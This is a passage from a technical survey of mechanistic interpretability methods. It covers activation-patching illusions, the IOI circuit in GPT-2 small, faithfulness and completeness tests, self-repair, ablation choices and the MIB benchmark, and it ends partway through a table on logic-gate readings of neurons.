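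In the IOI task, the S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass information to the later Name Mover heads about whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. The layer 8 MLP block lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found no significant role for it. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in this block's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They then patched along each direction between prompts that differed only in name order. The template, names, objects and places in these prompts were not in the training data.

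| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Predictions switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: whole hidden activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP: trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: only the part of the direction that W_out uses | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: only the part that W_out discards | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
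| Residual stream: only the part that the Name Movers use | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The fall is the share of the original logit difference that the patch removes, on average. When it is above 100%, the model tends to prefer the wrong name. Copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name, but copying only its value along one direction removed almost half the logit difference. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself, as in the two-coordinate example.

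The patch also made the block's contribution to the residual stream, along the direction that steers the Name Movers' attention, depend strongly on the order of the names. Without a patch, that dependence was weak.

The illusion did not require a trained MLP block. The researchers gave a copy of the block random weights, trained a direction in its activations, and added the resulting change to the real block's output. This reduced the logit difference more than the original direction had. The problem also occurs with multiple directions. Patching a trained set of 100 MLP directions removed 62% of the logit difference, but when the researchers split each direction into its used and discarded parts and patched all the parts together, the patch removed 17%.

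#### Why the residual stream is less exposed

The residual direction in the table is their example of a successful search, and evidence besides the patching result supports it. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most strongly shifts the Name Movers' attention was about 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Among the attention heads and MLP blocks, only the S-Inhibition heads wrote different amounts along it for the two name orders. Both results fit the heads' expected roles, in which the S-Inhibition heads write this information and the Name Movers use it.

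Makelov and colleagues argue that directions in the residual stream are safer in general because everything earlier layers contribute at a position passes through its residual stream, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP block through the skip connection. This argument covers only one position, because attention can still bring in information from others. Makelov and colleagues also found no direction after layer 8 that all later components ignored.

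They expect the illusion to be common wherever an unused MLP block lies between two components that pass information through the residual stream. The block's hidden activations will usually still reflect that information, and W_out can usually write in the direction that carries it. The architecture makes this argument plausible, but they demonstrated the illusion in only two tasks.

### Locating a fact and editing it

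The other task was factual recall in GPT-2 XL, with 40 pairs of facts. Each patch used a direction in an MLP block, trained to change the model's answer. For example, patching from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" would change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". These patches often succeeded. The effect disappeared when the patch kept only the part of the direction that the block's output matrix, W_out, uses, and copying the whole hidden activation had almost no effect.

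In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) report that the difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the discarded part of the direction and about 0.4 with the used part. The discarded part therefore supplied most of the difference that the patch used to change the answer.

This may explain why editing a fact can work even in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored, a finding that Makelov and colleagues cite from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Researchers often test whether they have located a fact by editing the model there, as Meng and colleagues did after causal tracing. The 2023 paper argues that a successful edit does not show that the location was necessary or the best place to edit.

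ROME, Meng and colleagues' editing method, adds a matrix abᵀ to W_out. For a hidden activation x, this adds (b·x)a to the block's output. Patching along v adds (v·h_A − v·h_B)W_out v. Each therefore adds a variable amount of a fixed vector, which is a for ROME and W_out v for the patch. Makelov and colleagues prove that for every patch along a single MLP direction, some ROME-type edit has the same effect on the block's output at that token.

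Changing the activations along one direction could closely match ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. Each change's score was the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. Removing the part of the direction that W_out discards brought every score below 0.001.

An edit can insert a new fact through a previously inactive route, in a layer that never stored the old fact. This is acceptable if the aim is to change the model, but it makes a successful edit weak evidence of where the model stored the old fact.

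### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think these patches reveal how networks spread information across many units. The two sides overlap, since Atticus Geiger, lead author of the original DAS paper, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the paper it criticises.

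Their main technical objection is that the test for the illusion can reject a correct direction. In the toy network, everyone agrees that the third coordinate carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that does not, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the whole direction gives an output of 5, while using only the part that affects the output gives 1.8. Most of the effect disappears, so the test would wrongly classify this direction as an illusion. Losing the effect after removing the part that does not affect the output is therefore evidence of an illusion, but does not prove it.

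Wu and colleagues also interpret the IOI result as a failure to find any relevant structure, because the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of predictions. They point out that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage when the probabilities barely change. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, for instance, the logit difference falls by about 50%.

This example fits the IOI result poorly. The average logit difference there was about 3.3, so a 46.7% fall is roughly 1.5 logits. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads carry the position signal, so one component could matter without switching many answers by itself.

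The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only produce the donor's answer, and would probably fail on other facts. A careful DAS study would test directions on new examples. The experiment still shows how easily a search can find a direction that works.

The two groups largely agree on the IOI measurements. Wu and colleagues' own directions switched about 70% of predictions when patched in the residual stream after layer 8, and 4% when patched in the MLP block. They found that no single head in layer 8 was enough. Patching the two most important heads together switched less than 20% of predictions, which suggests that the position signal is spread across several heads.

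The remaining disagreement is about how to describe the model. In the two-coordinate example, we could describe each state by its values along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Both values track the property, and their effects on the output cancel. Under this description, the patch reveals a real signal by changing one value without the other.

Makelov and colleagues accept that an MLP block could contain signals that exactly cancel, but think it unlikely that this happens so often, especially since a block with random weights gave the same result. They also assume that heads and MLP blocks are meaningful units, since otherwise one could always mix their activations to make a false direction look natural. Whether or not the block contains cancelling signals, the MLP direction is poor evidence that the block as a whole helps GPT-2 small solve the IOI task.

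### States that never occur together

Copying the whole residual state at one span avoids artificial mixtures within a vector, because each copied vector occurred in the donor run. But the states at other positions still come from the recipient prompt. Suppose the experimenter copies the second name's state from a "Mary" prompt into a "John" prompt at a middle layer. Earlier layers may already have moved information about "John" to the last token. If so, later layers receive information about "Mary" from one position and about "John" from another, a combination that may not occur in any ordinary run.

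Changing one span while holding the rest fixed unavoidably creates some mismatch, which becomes misleading if the model responds to the mismatch itself. Suppose the states at spans P and Q are both 0 in one run and both 1 in the other, and a later unit computes Q × (1 − P). The unit is inactive in both runs, but copying Q = 1 into the run where P = 0 activates it. The patch has produced an interaction that never occurs in ordinary runs. In other cases, patching a single site can miss an interaction that the model does use.

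Grant, Han and colleagues (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, 2025) study edited states that fall outside the range the model normally produces. They prove that copying some coordinates from one natural state into another can always produce an unnatural state, unless every combination of the coordinates' natural values is itself natural. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. The same reasoning applies to a span patch if we treat the states at all positions as one long vector.

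The language-model experiments tested three methods that alter a state: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing the state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search (DAS). All three produced states that differed more from natural states than natural states differed from one another. The experiments did not test ordinary full-state patches, so the results do not show how often mismatched spans occur.

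#### Harmless and harmful divergence

A patch can produce an unnatural state without invalidating the result. Suppose the patched state is h + d, where h is a natural state and d is the unnatural part. If the next weight matrix W gives Wd = 0, then W(h + d) = Wh and the later computation is unchanged. A change in a value's size is also harmless if later layers use only its sign. Grant and colleagues stress that whether an unnatural state is harmless depends on the claim being tested, since an edit may leave a layer's output unchanged but alter the steps inside it.

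They give an example of a harmful edit in a small network with three hidden units. The network assigns a state to class A if the sum of the units is positive. Each class has two natural states, and the edit adds the average difference between the classes to the B states.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
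| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edited states move to class A, with the same two sums as the natural A states, but one does so only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural state. Moving the edited states to the nearest mixture of natural A states removes this effect, which Grant and colleagues take as confirmation that it was artificial. However, the move also removes the effect that used unit 1, because the midpoint of the two A states has a sum of 0. Losing an effect this way therefore doesn't prove that it was artificial.

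Testing only one set of prompts may also miss an artificial route, because its effects can depend on context. In an extension of the same network, the edited state gives class A in some contexts, but in others it gives a third class that the natural state would not give there.

#### Keeping edits closer to natural states

Grant and colleagues reduced divergence by adding a penalty to DAS training. For each patch, they averaged natural states that had the intended values and penalised the patched state's distance from this average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, training on a version of this penalty alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept accuracy above 99%. Directions trained this way also worked better on classes outside the training set.

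The penalty lowers the risk of an artificial route but does not rule one out. It also requires a trained direction, so it cannot be used on an ordinary full-state patch. Steering means changing a state to push the output towards a target. For this, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) instead describes moving the state along a curved surface fitted to natural states. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that following such a curve keeps outputs closer to the intended distribution than moving in a straight line.

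### Checks for an artificial route

If copying one direction (a partial patch) changes the answer but copying the whole component (a full patch) does not, the direction may work through a route that is normally inactive. Signals that cancel each other could produce the same result, so further tests are needed to tell the two explanations apart.

An experimenter can check for inactive directions by splitting the patched direction into the part that later weights use and the part they discard, patching the used part alone, and measuring how much each part varies across natural prompts. If the used part hardly varies across those prompts but has a large effect after the full patch, the patch may be working through a route the model does not normally use. Failing this test should not settle the question, because of Wu and colleagues' counterexample.

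**Measure the distance from natural states.** *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, fits a normal distribution to each component's natural activations. It then computes the patched activation's Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much each direction normally varies:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here a is the patched activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the natural ones. The library flags distances above 2 and labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference. In a normal distribution with 768 dimensions, a typical natural state has a distance of about 28, so it is better to set the distance threshold using held-out natural states. A large effect also does not show that the route is artificial. When a patch covers a span of positions, each copied vector will look normal by itself, so the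 experimenter should measure combinations of positions and the states in later layers.

The size of an edit can also help show whether it works through a route the model normally uses. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested steering vectors in one Qwen and one Llama model. The vectors produced 54% and 82% of the effect of patching all the remaining layers, but they were 77 and 26 times as large as the median natural change. At natural size, they had little effect. Replacing the state at one layer with the natural target state produced less than 2% of the full patching effect. The large vectors therefore did not work by recreating the state the model normally uses.

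A different intervention can help confirm that the model normally uses the route. For the IOI direction, one could stop the S-Inhibition heads from writing along it in a clean run and check whether the Name Movers' attention shifts. The Laya researchers did something similar when they blocked attention from the markers to the names without patching any state. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) count tests of alternative pathways among the stronger evidence for a mechanism, above a targeted edit with the predicted effect.

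These checks can themselves be tested. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) modifies real models by adding pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts. The researchers know which edits activate the added pathways, so they can score how well each method detects them.

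## What must be shown before a circuit can be called complete?

Even if a residual patch works through the model's normal route, it shows an effect at only one span. A circuit claim adds four things:

- which components write the state at that span
- which later components read it
- which connections carry the information between them
- that the model uses nothing else for the behaviour

In GPT-2 small, patching the last token's state after layer 8 can change the answer to an IOI prompt. According to the proposed circuit, the S-Inhibition heads write the relevant part of this state, which the Name Movers use to determine where to attend. Experiments on these heads can support that explanation, but showing that nothing else matters also requires experiments on the heads outside the circuit.

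### Finding the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using path patching. An ordinary patch to a head's output can affect every later component, so it doesn't show which of them uses that output. Path patching changes only what a chosen target receives:

1. Run the clean prompt and a corrupted one with three unrelated names, and save the outputs of all the heads.
2. Choose a head and a target, which may be the logits or an input to a later head.
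3. Run the clean prompt again, but send the head's corrupted output to the target. The change can travel through skip connections and MLP blocks, but every other head on the way keeps its clean output.
4. Let everything after the target recompute, and record the change in the logit difference.

With the logits as the target, corrupting any of the three Name Movers (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) greatly lowered the logit difference, and corrupting either of the two Negative Name Movers (L10H7 and L11H10) greatly raised it.

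The next step was to trace the inputs to the heads already found. An attention head sets its attention weights by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each available position, then uses those weights to mix the values from these positions. Path patching into the Name Movers' queries identified the four S-Inhibition heads. Patching into the S-Inhibition heads' values identified four heads at the second "John". Two are Duplicate Token heads, which attend to the first "John", and two are Induction heads, which attend to the token after it. Patching into the Induction heads' keys identified two Previous Token heads.

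Wang and colleagues also tested what these connections carry. They replaced the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction heads with outputs from sentences with a different position signal. This reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. So these early heads mainly pass on where the name first occurred, which a residual patch alone could not have shown.

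The search did not cover the MLP blocks. Ablating any single MLP block after the first left the model performing well, but ablating all of these blocks together made it unable to do the task. The circuit is therefore a proposal about which attention heads matter, assuming the MLP blocks are working.

Testing one head at a time also missed the eight Backup Name Movers, which Wang and colleagues found by repeating the path patching with all three Name Movers ablated. Of the four backups that do not resemble Name Movers, two copy both names equally, one mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues chose to stop at eight, and their second search could not find heads that become active only when the backups are ablated too.

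### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues defined three criteria for checking the circuit. Let M be the full model, C the circuit and F(C) the average logit difference when every head outside C is ablated. The symbol \ means "without", so M \ K is the model with the set of heads K ablated.

**Faithfulness:** the circuit performs about as well as the model, so this gap is small:

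|F(M) − F(C)|

**Completeness:** the circuit and the model still perform alike after the same heads are removed from both, so this gap is small for every subset K of C:

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

**Minimality:** every head v in the circuit matters in at least one setting, so for each v there is some set K of other heads in the circuit for which this change is large:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

A test of completeness has to compare the circuit with the model because a faithful circuit can leave out a spare route. Suppose a model has two identical routes, C₁ and C₂. The logit difference is 3 if either route works and 0 if neither does. A researcher finds C₁ and proposes it as the circuit.

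| Removed from both | Circuit C₁ | Full model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C₁ | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The circuit, which contains only C₁, is perfectly faithful. But once C₁ is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit is empty, while the model can still do the task using C₂. Removing C₁ from the circuit alone would not reveal the problem, since an empty circuit is bound to fail.

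The same example shows why minimality allows other heads to be removed first. If the circuit contains both routes, removing C₁ changes nothing while C₂ remains. After C₂ is ablated, removing C₁ lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0, so both routes belong in the circuit.

#### How the IOI circuit scored

The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, or 87% of it. Every head also passed the minimality test, but some passed narrowly, with the smallest effects about 1% of the model's logit difference.

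Completeness was harder to test, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets built by a greedy search to maximize the gap. The random subsets and the classes gave small gaps, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09 logits, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete by the researchers' own criterion. The subsets found by the greedy search mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers had no explanation for them.

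They also tested a simpler circuit without the Backup or Negative Name Movers. Its gap from the model was only 0.1 logits, smaller than the full circuit's, so anyone who measured only faithfulness would have preferred it. But when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the model and the simpler circuit, the model did much better, which showed that the simpler circuit was less complete because it lacked the backups.

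### Self-repair

Backup heads are one example of self-repair, in which later parts of a model change after an ablation and make up for some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measures it on the logit of the correct next token:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly, but removing that contribution lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

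McGrath and colleagues call the compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than losing its direct contribution alone would have done, even though ablation also deprives later layers of that layer's output.

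When an attention layer was ablated in these examples, only one later attention layer compensated for the loss, but late MLP blocks also did. These blocks normally lower the score of the model's top answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. When the ablated layer was layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from MLP blocks.

Some self-repair involves no backup component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* estimates that this may account for about 30% of self-repair. The effect was common for one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where that head contributed most. It occurred on 91% of those tokens when the replacement came from other text, and on all of them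 under zero ablation. So self-repair is a reason to look for missing heads, but it doesn't prove that there are any.

Because of self-repair, a search that ablates one head at a time can miss both a main component and its backup. Ablating the main component may do little damage because the backup takes over, and ablating the backup may do little because the main component still works.

Mueller compares redundant components to two children throwing rocks at a bottle. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. A researcher who has found Suzy's rock can remove it and discover Billy's. If both rocks hit at the same moment, the bottle still breaks when either one is removed, so the researcher has no obvious place to start. Mueller therefore recommends ablating sets of components and using both noising and denoising. In 2024 it was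 still unclear whether large language models contain such simultaneous causes.

#### Connections that do not form a chain

Testing two connections separately also doesn't establish that information flows through both to the answer. Head A may affect head B, and B may affect the output, without A affecting the output. In Mueller's example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the boulder did not save the hiker.

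Keeping only components that affect the final output can also leave part of the mechanism unexplained. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M contained a feature for "the next item" with nothing leading into it. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the final answer, and found a sequence of earlier features that detected single numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing lists. These features help explain how the model produced the "next item" feature, but a search based only on the final answer had omitted them.

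### How the ablation method changes the score

A faithfulness score describes a circuit together with the ablation used to test it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. They then tested the IOI circuit in several ways:

- Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores.
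- Using outputs from individual three-name prompts instead of their mean gave lower scores, though for connections the difference was not statistically significant.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only the positions that the circuit specifies, gave lower scores.
- Using more prompts to calculate the mean gave higher scores.

Ablating connections at the specified positions comes closest to what Wang and colleagues proposed. The median score with this method was well over 100%, which is a poor match because it means the circuit typically favored the right name more strongly than the model did.

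The order of averaging matters too. Here is an invented example with two prompts.

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.25 | 187.5% |

Dividing the averages gives a perfect 100%, but averaging the two shares gives 187.5%. You can't tell from either number that the circuit is wrong on both prompts. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues calculated the share for each prompt before averaging, and got substantially higher scores.

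#### Prompts on which the circuit fails

The scores also varied widely between prompts, with some outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Some of the variation came from name order. The score was consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the opening clause ("John and Mary ... John") than when it came second ("Mary and John ... John"). A researcher should therefore report the two orders separately and look for something in the model that processes them differently.

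Wang and colleagues found another kind of prompt that their account does not fully cover. They reasoned that if the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a short sentence about Mary after the one that introduces John and Mary, so that both names occurred twice before the answer. On these prompts, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model wrongly ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, this error occurred only 0.4% of the time.

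The circuit therefore led to a correct prediction about new prompts. But on the confusing prompts, the S-Inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original sentences did not contain. The researchers did not work out the full mechanism in this case.

#### The ablation helps define the task

Miller and colleagues show with a Tracr model that the ablation method can change which connections a circuit needs, even when the circuit is already known. The model calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the connection. Replacing the connection's value with its value on another input preserves the information, so the circuit can leave the connection out.

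An earlier study had tested three circuit-finding algorithms on this model and another Tracr model. The algorithms replaced values with those from other inputs, or estimated the effect of doing so, but the study graded them against the circuit for zero ablation, and none recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the circuit for the matching ablation, and tested connections throughout, all three recovered that circuit perfectly.

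In the IOI task, too, a circuit can be complete under zero ablation and incomplete under mean ablation, or the reverse. This is because zero ablation also removes the information that a name should come next, which mean ablation over similar sentences leaves in place.

### Comparing circuits with the model and with chance

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests that do not require a search through subsets:

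- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half the prompts. The researchers allowed the circuit's share to be between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence:** after the circuit is removed, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be statistically independent of the full model's score. Any dependence suggests that the rest of the model still has relevant information.
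- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of an irrelevant connection, they added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

They tested six published circuits. Two were in Tracr models, where the correct circuit is known. Two more were in small transformers: the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, and the docstring circuit, which predicts variable names in Python documentation. The last two, the IOI and greater-than circuits, were in GPT-2 small.

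| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Failing the independence test is direct evidence that a circuit is incomplete under the ablation used. Passing it is weaker evidence of completeness, because Shi and colleagues did not study how often the test would miss a real dependence. The equivalence test counts only which score is higher, so a circuit with large errors in both directions could pass.

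The IOI circuit could pass an earlier minimality test and fail a later one because the tests differed. Wang and colleagues tested heads and could remove other heads first, so a backup could count as necessary. Shi and colleagues tested single connections with the rest of the circuit in place. They could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about 50% of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

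These circuits are still far better than random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four circuits found in trained transformers also did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model.

A large drop in performance after removing a circuit is not enough to show that the circuit contains everything relevant. For the IOI and greater-than tasks, ablating the whole model with values from the corrupted prompt did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This pattern disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zero ablation.

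### What noising and denoising leave out

The AND, OR and ADDER gates described by Chen and colleagues help explain why a search can find a circuit that is faithful but incomplete. Their toy model outputs (A₁ AND A₂) + (A₃ OR A₄), which equals 2 when every component is active.

| Proposed circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Output of the model without the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄ | 2 | 0 |
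| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 2 | 1 |
| A₁, A₃, A₄ | 1 | 0 |

The circuit without A₄ is smaller than the full one and equally faithful, so a search for the smallest faithful circuit will drop A₄ or A₃. The circuit without A₂ has the opposite fault, because it cannot produce the full output by itself, although removing it from the model destroys the behaviour.

A greedy search based on noising removes connections one at a time. It can remove A₄ because A₃ still works, but it must then keep A₃. A method that estimates each connection's effect separately in the intact model finds no effect for either one, so it may remove both. Denoising finds both inputs to the OR gate but can miss inputs to the AND gate, so Chen and colleagues combine the two searches.

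In the IOI circuit, Chen and colleagues found that OR gates usually joined heads in nearby layers, while ADDER gates often combined early and late components and relied more on MLP outputs. So heads with the same role in neighbouring layers are a sensible place to look for missing backups.

Chen and colleagues measure completeness by removing the whole circuit from the model and seeing how much the output changes. They prefer this to Wang and colleagues' test, which samples subsets of the circuit, because sampling too few can give unreliable results. But removing the whole circuit tests only one subset, and even combined with a faithfulness test, it can fail to detect that the circuit is missing a component.

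Suppose a model works if any two of three heads, A, B and C, are active, and the proposed circuit contains only A and B. The circuit works alone, so it is faithful. Removing it from the model leaves only C, so the behaviour disappears. Yet the circuit is incomplete because it lacks C. Removing A from both the circuit and the full model reveals this, because the circuit then has only B and fails, while the model still has B and C and works. Smaller subsets of the circuit are therefore worth removing too, even when removing the whole circuit gives the expected result.

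### Causal scrubbing

Researchers can identify all the right heads in a circuit and still be wrong about what those heads do. Redwood Research proposed causal scrubbing in 2022 to test such explanations. The experimenter specifies which features of the prompt each component's output should depend on, then replaces that output with the same component's output on another prompt that shares those features. If the explanation is right, the model's behaviour should hardly change.

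For example, if a Duplicate Token head passes on only the position of the first "John", its output on a sentence with a different repeated name in the same position should work just as well. Wang and colleagues made such a replacement by changing the repeated name but keeping its position. Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements that an account allows, including giving components outside the circuit their outputs from unrelated prompts.

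Causal scrubbing treats every path from input to output separately, because one component may need different replacements on different paths. Miller and colleagues point out that this is often impractical, since the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and they left it out of their own experiments. A vague account of a circuit can also pass the test too easily. If it allows every component to depend on the whole prompt, the experimenter can't replace anything, so the behaviour stays the same.

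### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares circuit-finding methods on the same models and prompts. It covers the IOI task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. It scores submissions on private test prompts, which for the IOI task contain names and objects absent from the training prompts.

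The benchmark defines faithfulness as

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the model. Each method supplies circuits of different sizes, and two measures summarise f as the share of connections in the circuit, k, goes from 0 to 1:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

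CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

A higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better and means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behaviour departs from the model's in either direction, so 0 is best.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of a public competition on the benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods. These are some of the CMD scores from November 2025:

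| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Estimate each connection's patch effect from a gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Average gradients over several altered inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Keep connections whose effect has a consistent sign | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Score whole paths from input to output | 0.02 | 0.57 | Not reported |

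The best methods reach a CMD close to zero on the IOI task, but a method that does well on one model or task can do badly on another. A low CMD is also little evidence about small circuits, because circuits with less than a tenth of the model's connections make up only a tenth of the range of sizes it covers.

An incomplete circuit can also get a high CPR score. The best competition entry for the IOI task in GPT-2 small scored 2.43, so its circuits favoured the right answer much more strongly than the full model does. A circuit can achieve this by leaving out components such as the Negative Name Movers.

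The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. The best baseline that Arad and colleagues list distinguished the connections in that circuit from the others with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.44 for random scores. Even when faithfulness is high, there is therefore considerable room for error about which connections belong to the circuit.

Neither CPR nor CMD tests completeness, because neither compares the circuit with the model after removing the same parts from both. A method that finds only one of two interchangeable routes can still get a perfect CMD. The benchmark is therefore good evidence of progress in finding faithful circuits, but a high rank doesn't justify calling a circuit complete.

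### From a residual patch to a circuit claim

A researcher who starts with a residual patch could build up to a circuit claim as follows:

1. **Define the task.** Choose the prompts, output measure, ablation and acceptable error, and set aside new prompts for the final tests.
2. **Locate the information.** Patch different layers and spans to find where the effect is and when it moves.
3. **Find the writers and readers.** Patch the components around that point, then use path patching to test the connections between them. Use both noising and denoising.
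4. **Look for backups.** Ablate the components found so far as a group and repeat the search. Continue until further rounds find nothing above the chosen threshold.
5. **Run the circuit alone.** Report faithfulness for individual prompts and types of prompt as well as the average.
6. **Test completeness.** Remove the whole circuit from the model. Then remove the same subsets from the circuit and the model, including random sets, sets with one role and sets chosen to make the gap as large as possible.
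7. **Test minimality.** Check that each component matters in at least one setting, and compare the circuit with random ones.
8. **Repeat the tests.** Use the new prompts and at least one other reasonable ablation.

If a study stops early, its wording should match the tests it has completed.

| Evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Residual patch | "Patching this state changes the answer on these prompts." |
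| Path patching | "These heads affect the answer through these connections." |
| Faithfulness | "This circuit recovers 87% of the average logit difference under mean ablation." |
| Completeness on sampled subsets | "The largest gap we found between the circuit and the model was 0.2 logits, across 5,000 subsets." |

If nobody has tested a circuit for completeness, it is better described as "a circuit sufficient to recover most of the behaviour under this ablation" than as "the circuit" or "the mechanism", partly because another circuit might do equally well. The IOI circuit could be described as "a circuit of 26 heads that recovers 87% of the average logit difference under mean ablation, but is incomplete".

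## Can several different circuits explain the same behaviour?

Even in a very small network, many different circuits can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit, and found thousands of explanations that fitted one of the networks perfectly. Later studies found something similar in language models, where it is harder to tell whether a model has several mechanisms for a task or the circuits found are partial descriptions of one mechanism.

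### Every explanation of a tiny network

One of the networks has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations of this network in two ways.

They listed every set of neurons and connections that linked the inputs to the output, ran each set with the rest of the network removed, and kept those that always gave the right answer. This left 85 perfect circuits. They then tried to describe each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR.

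The same neuron can often pass for more than one gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of its two inputs. To read it as a gate, we have to choose a cut-off above which the activation counts as 1:

| Inputs | Activation | Cut-off at 0.5 | Cut-off at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
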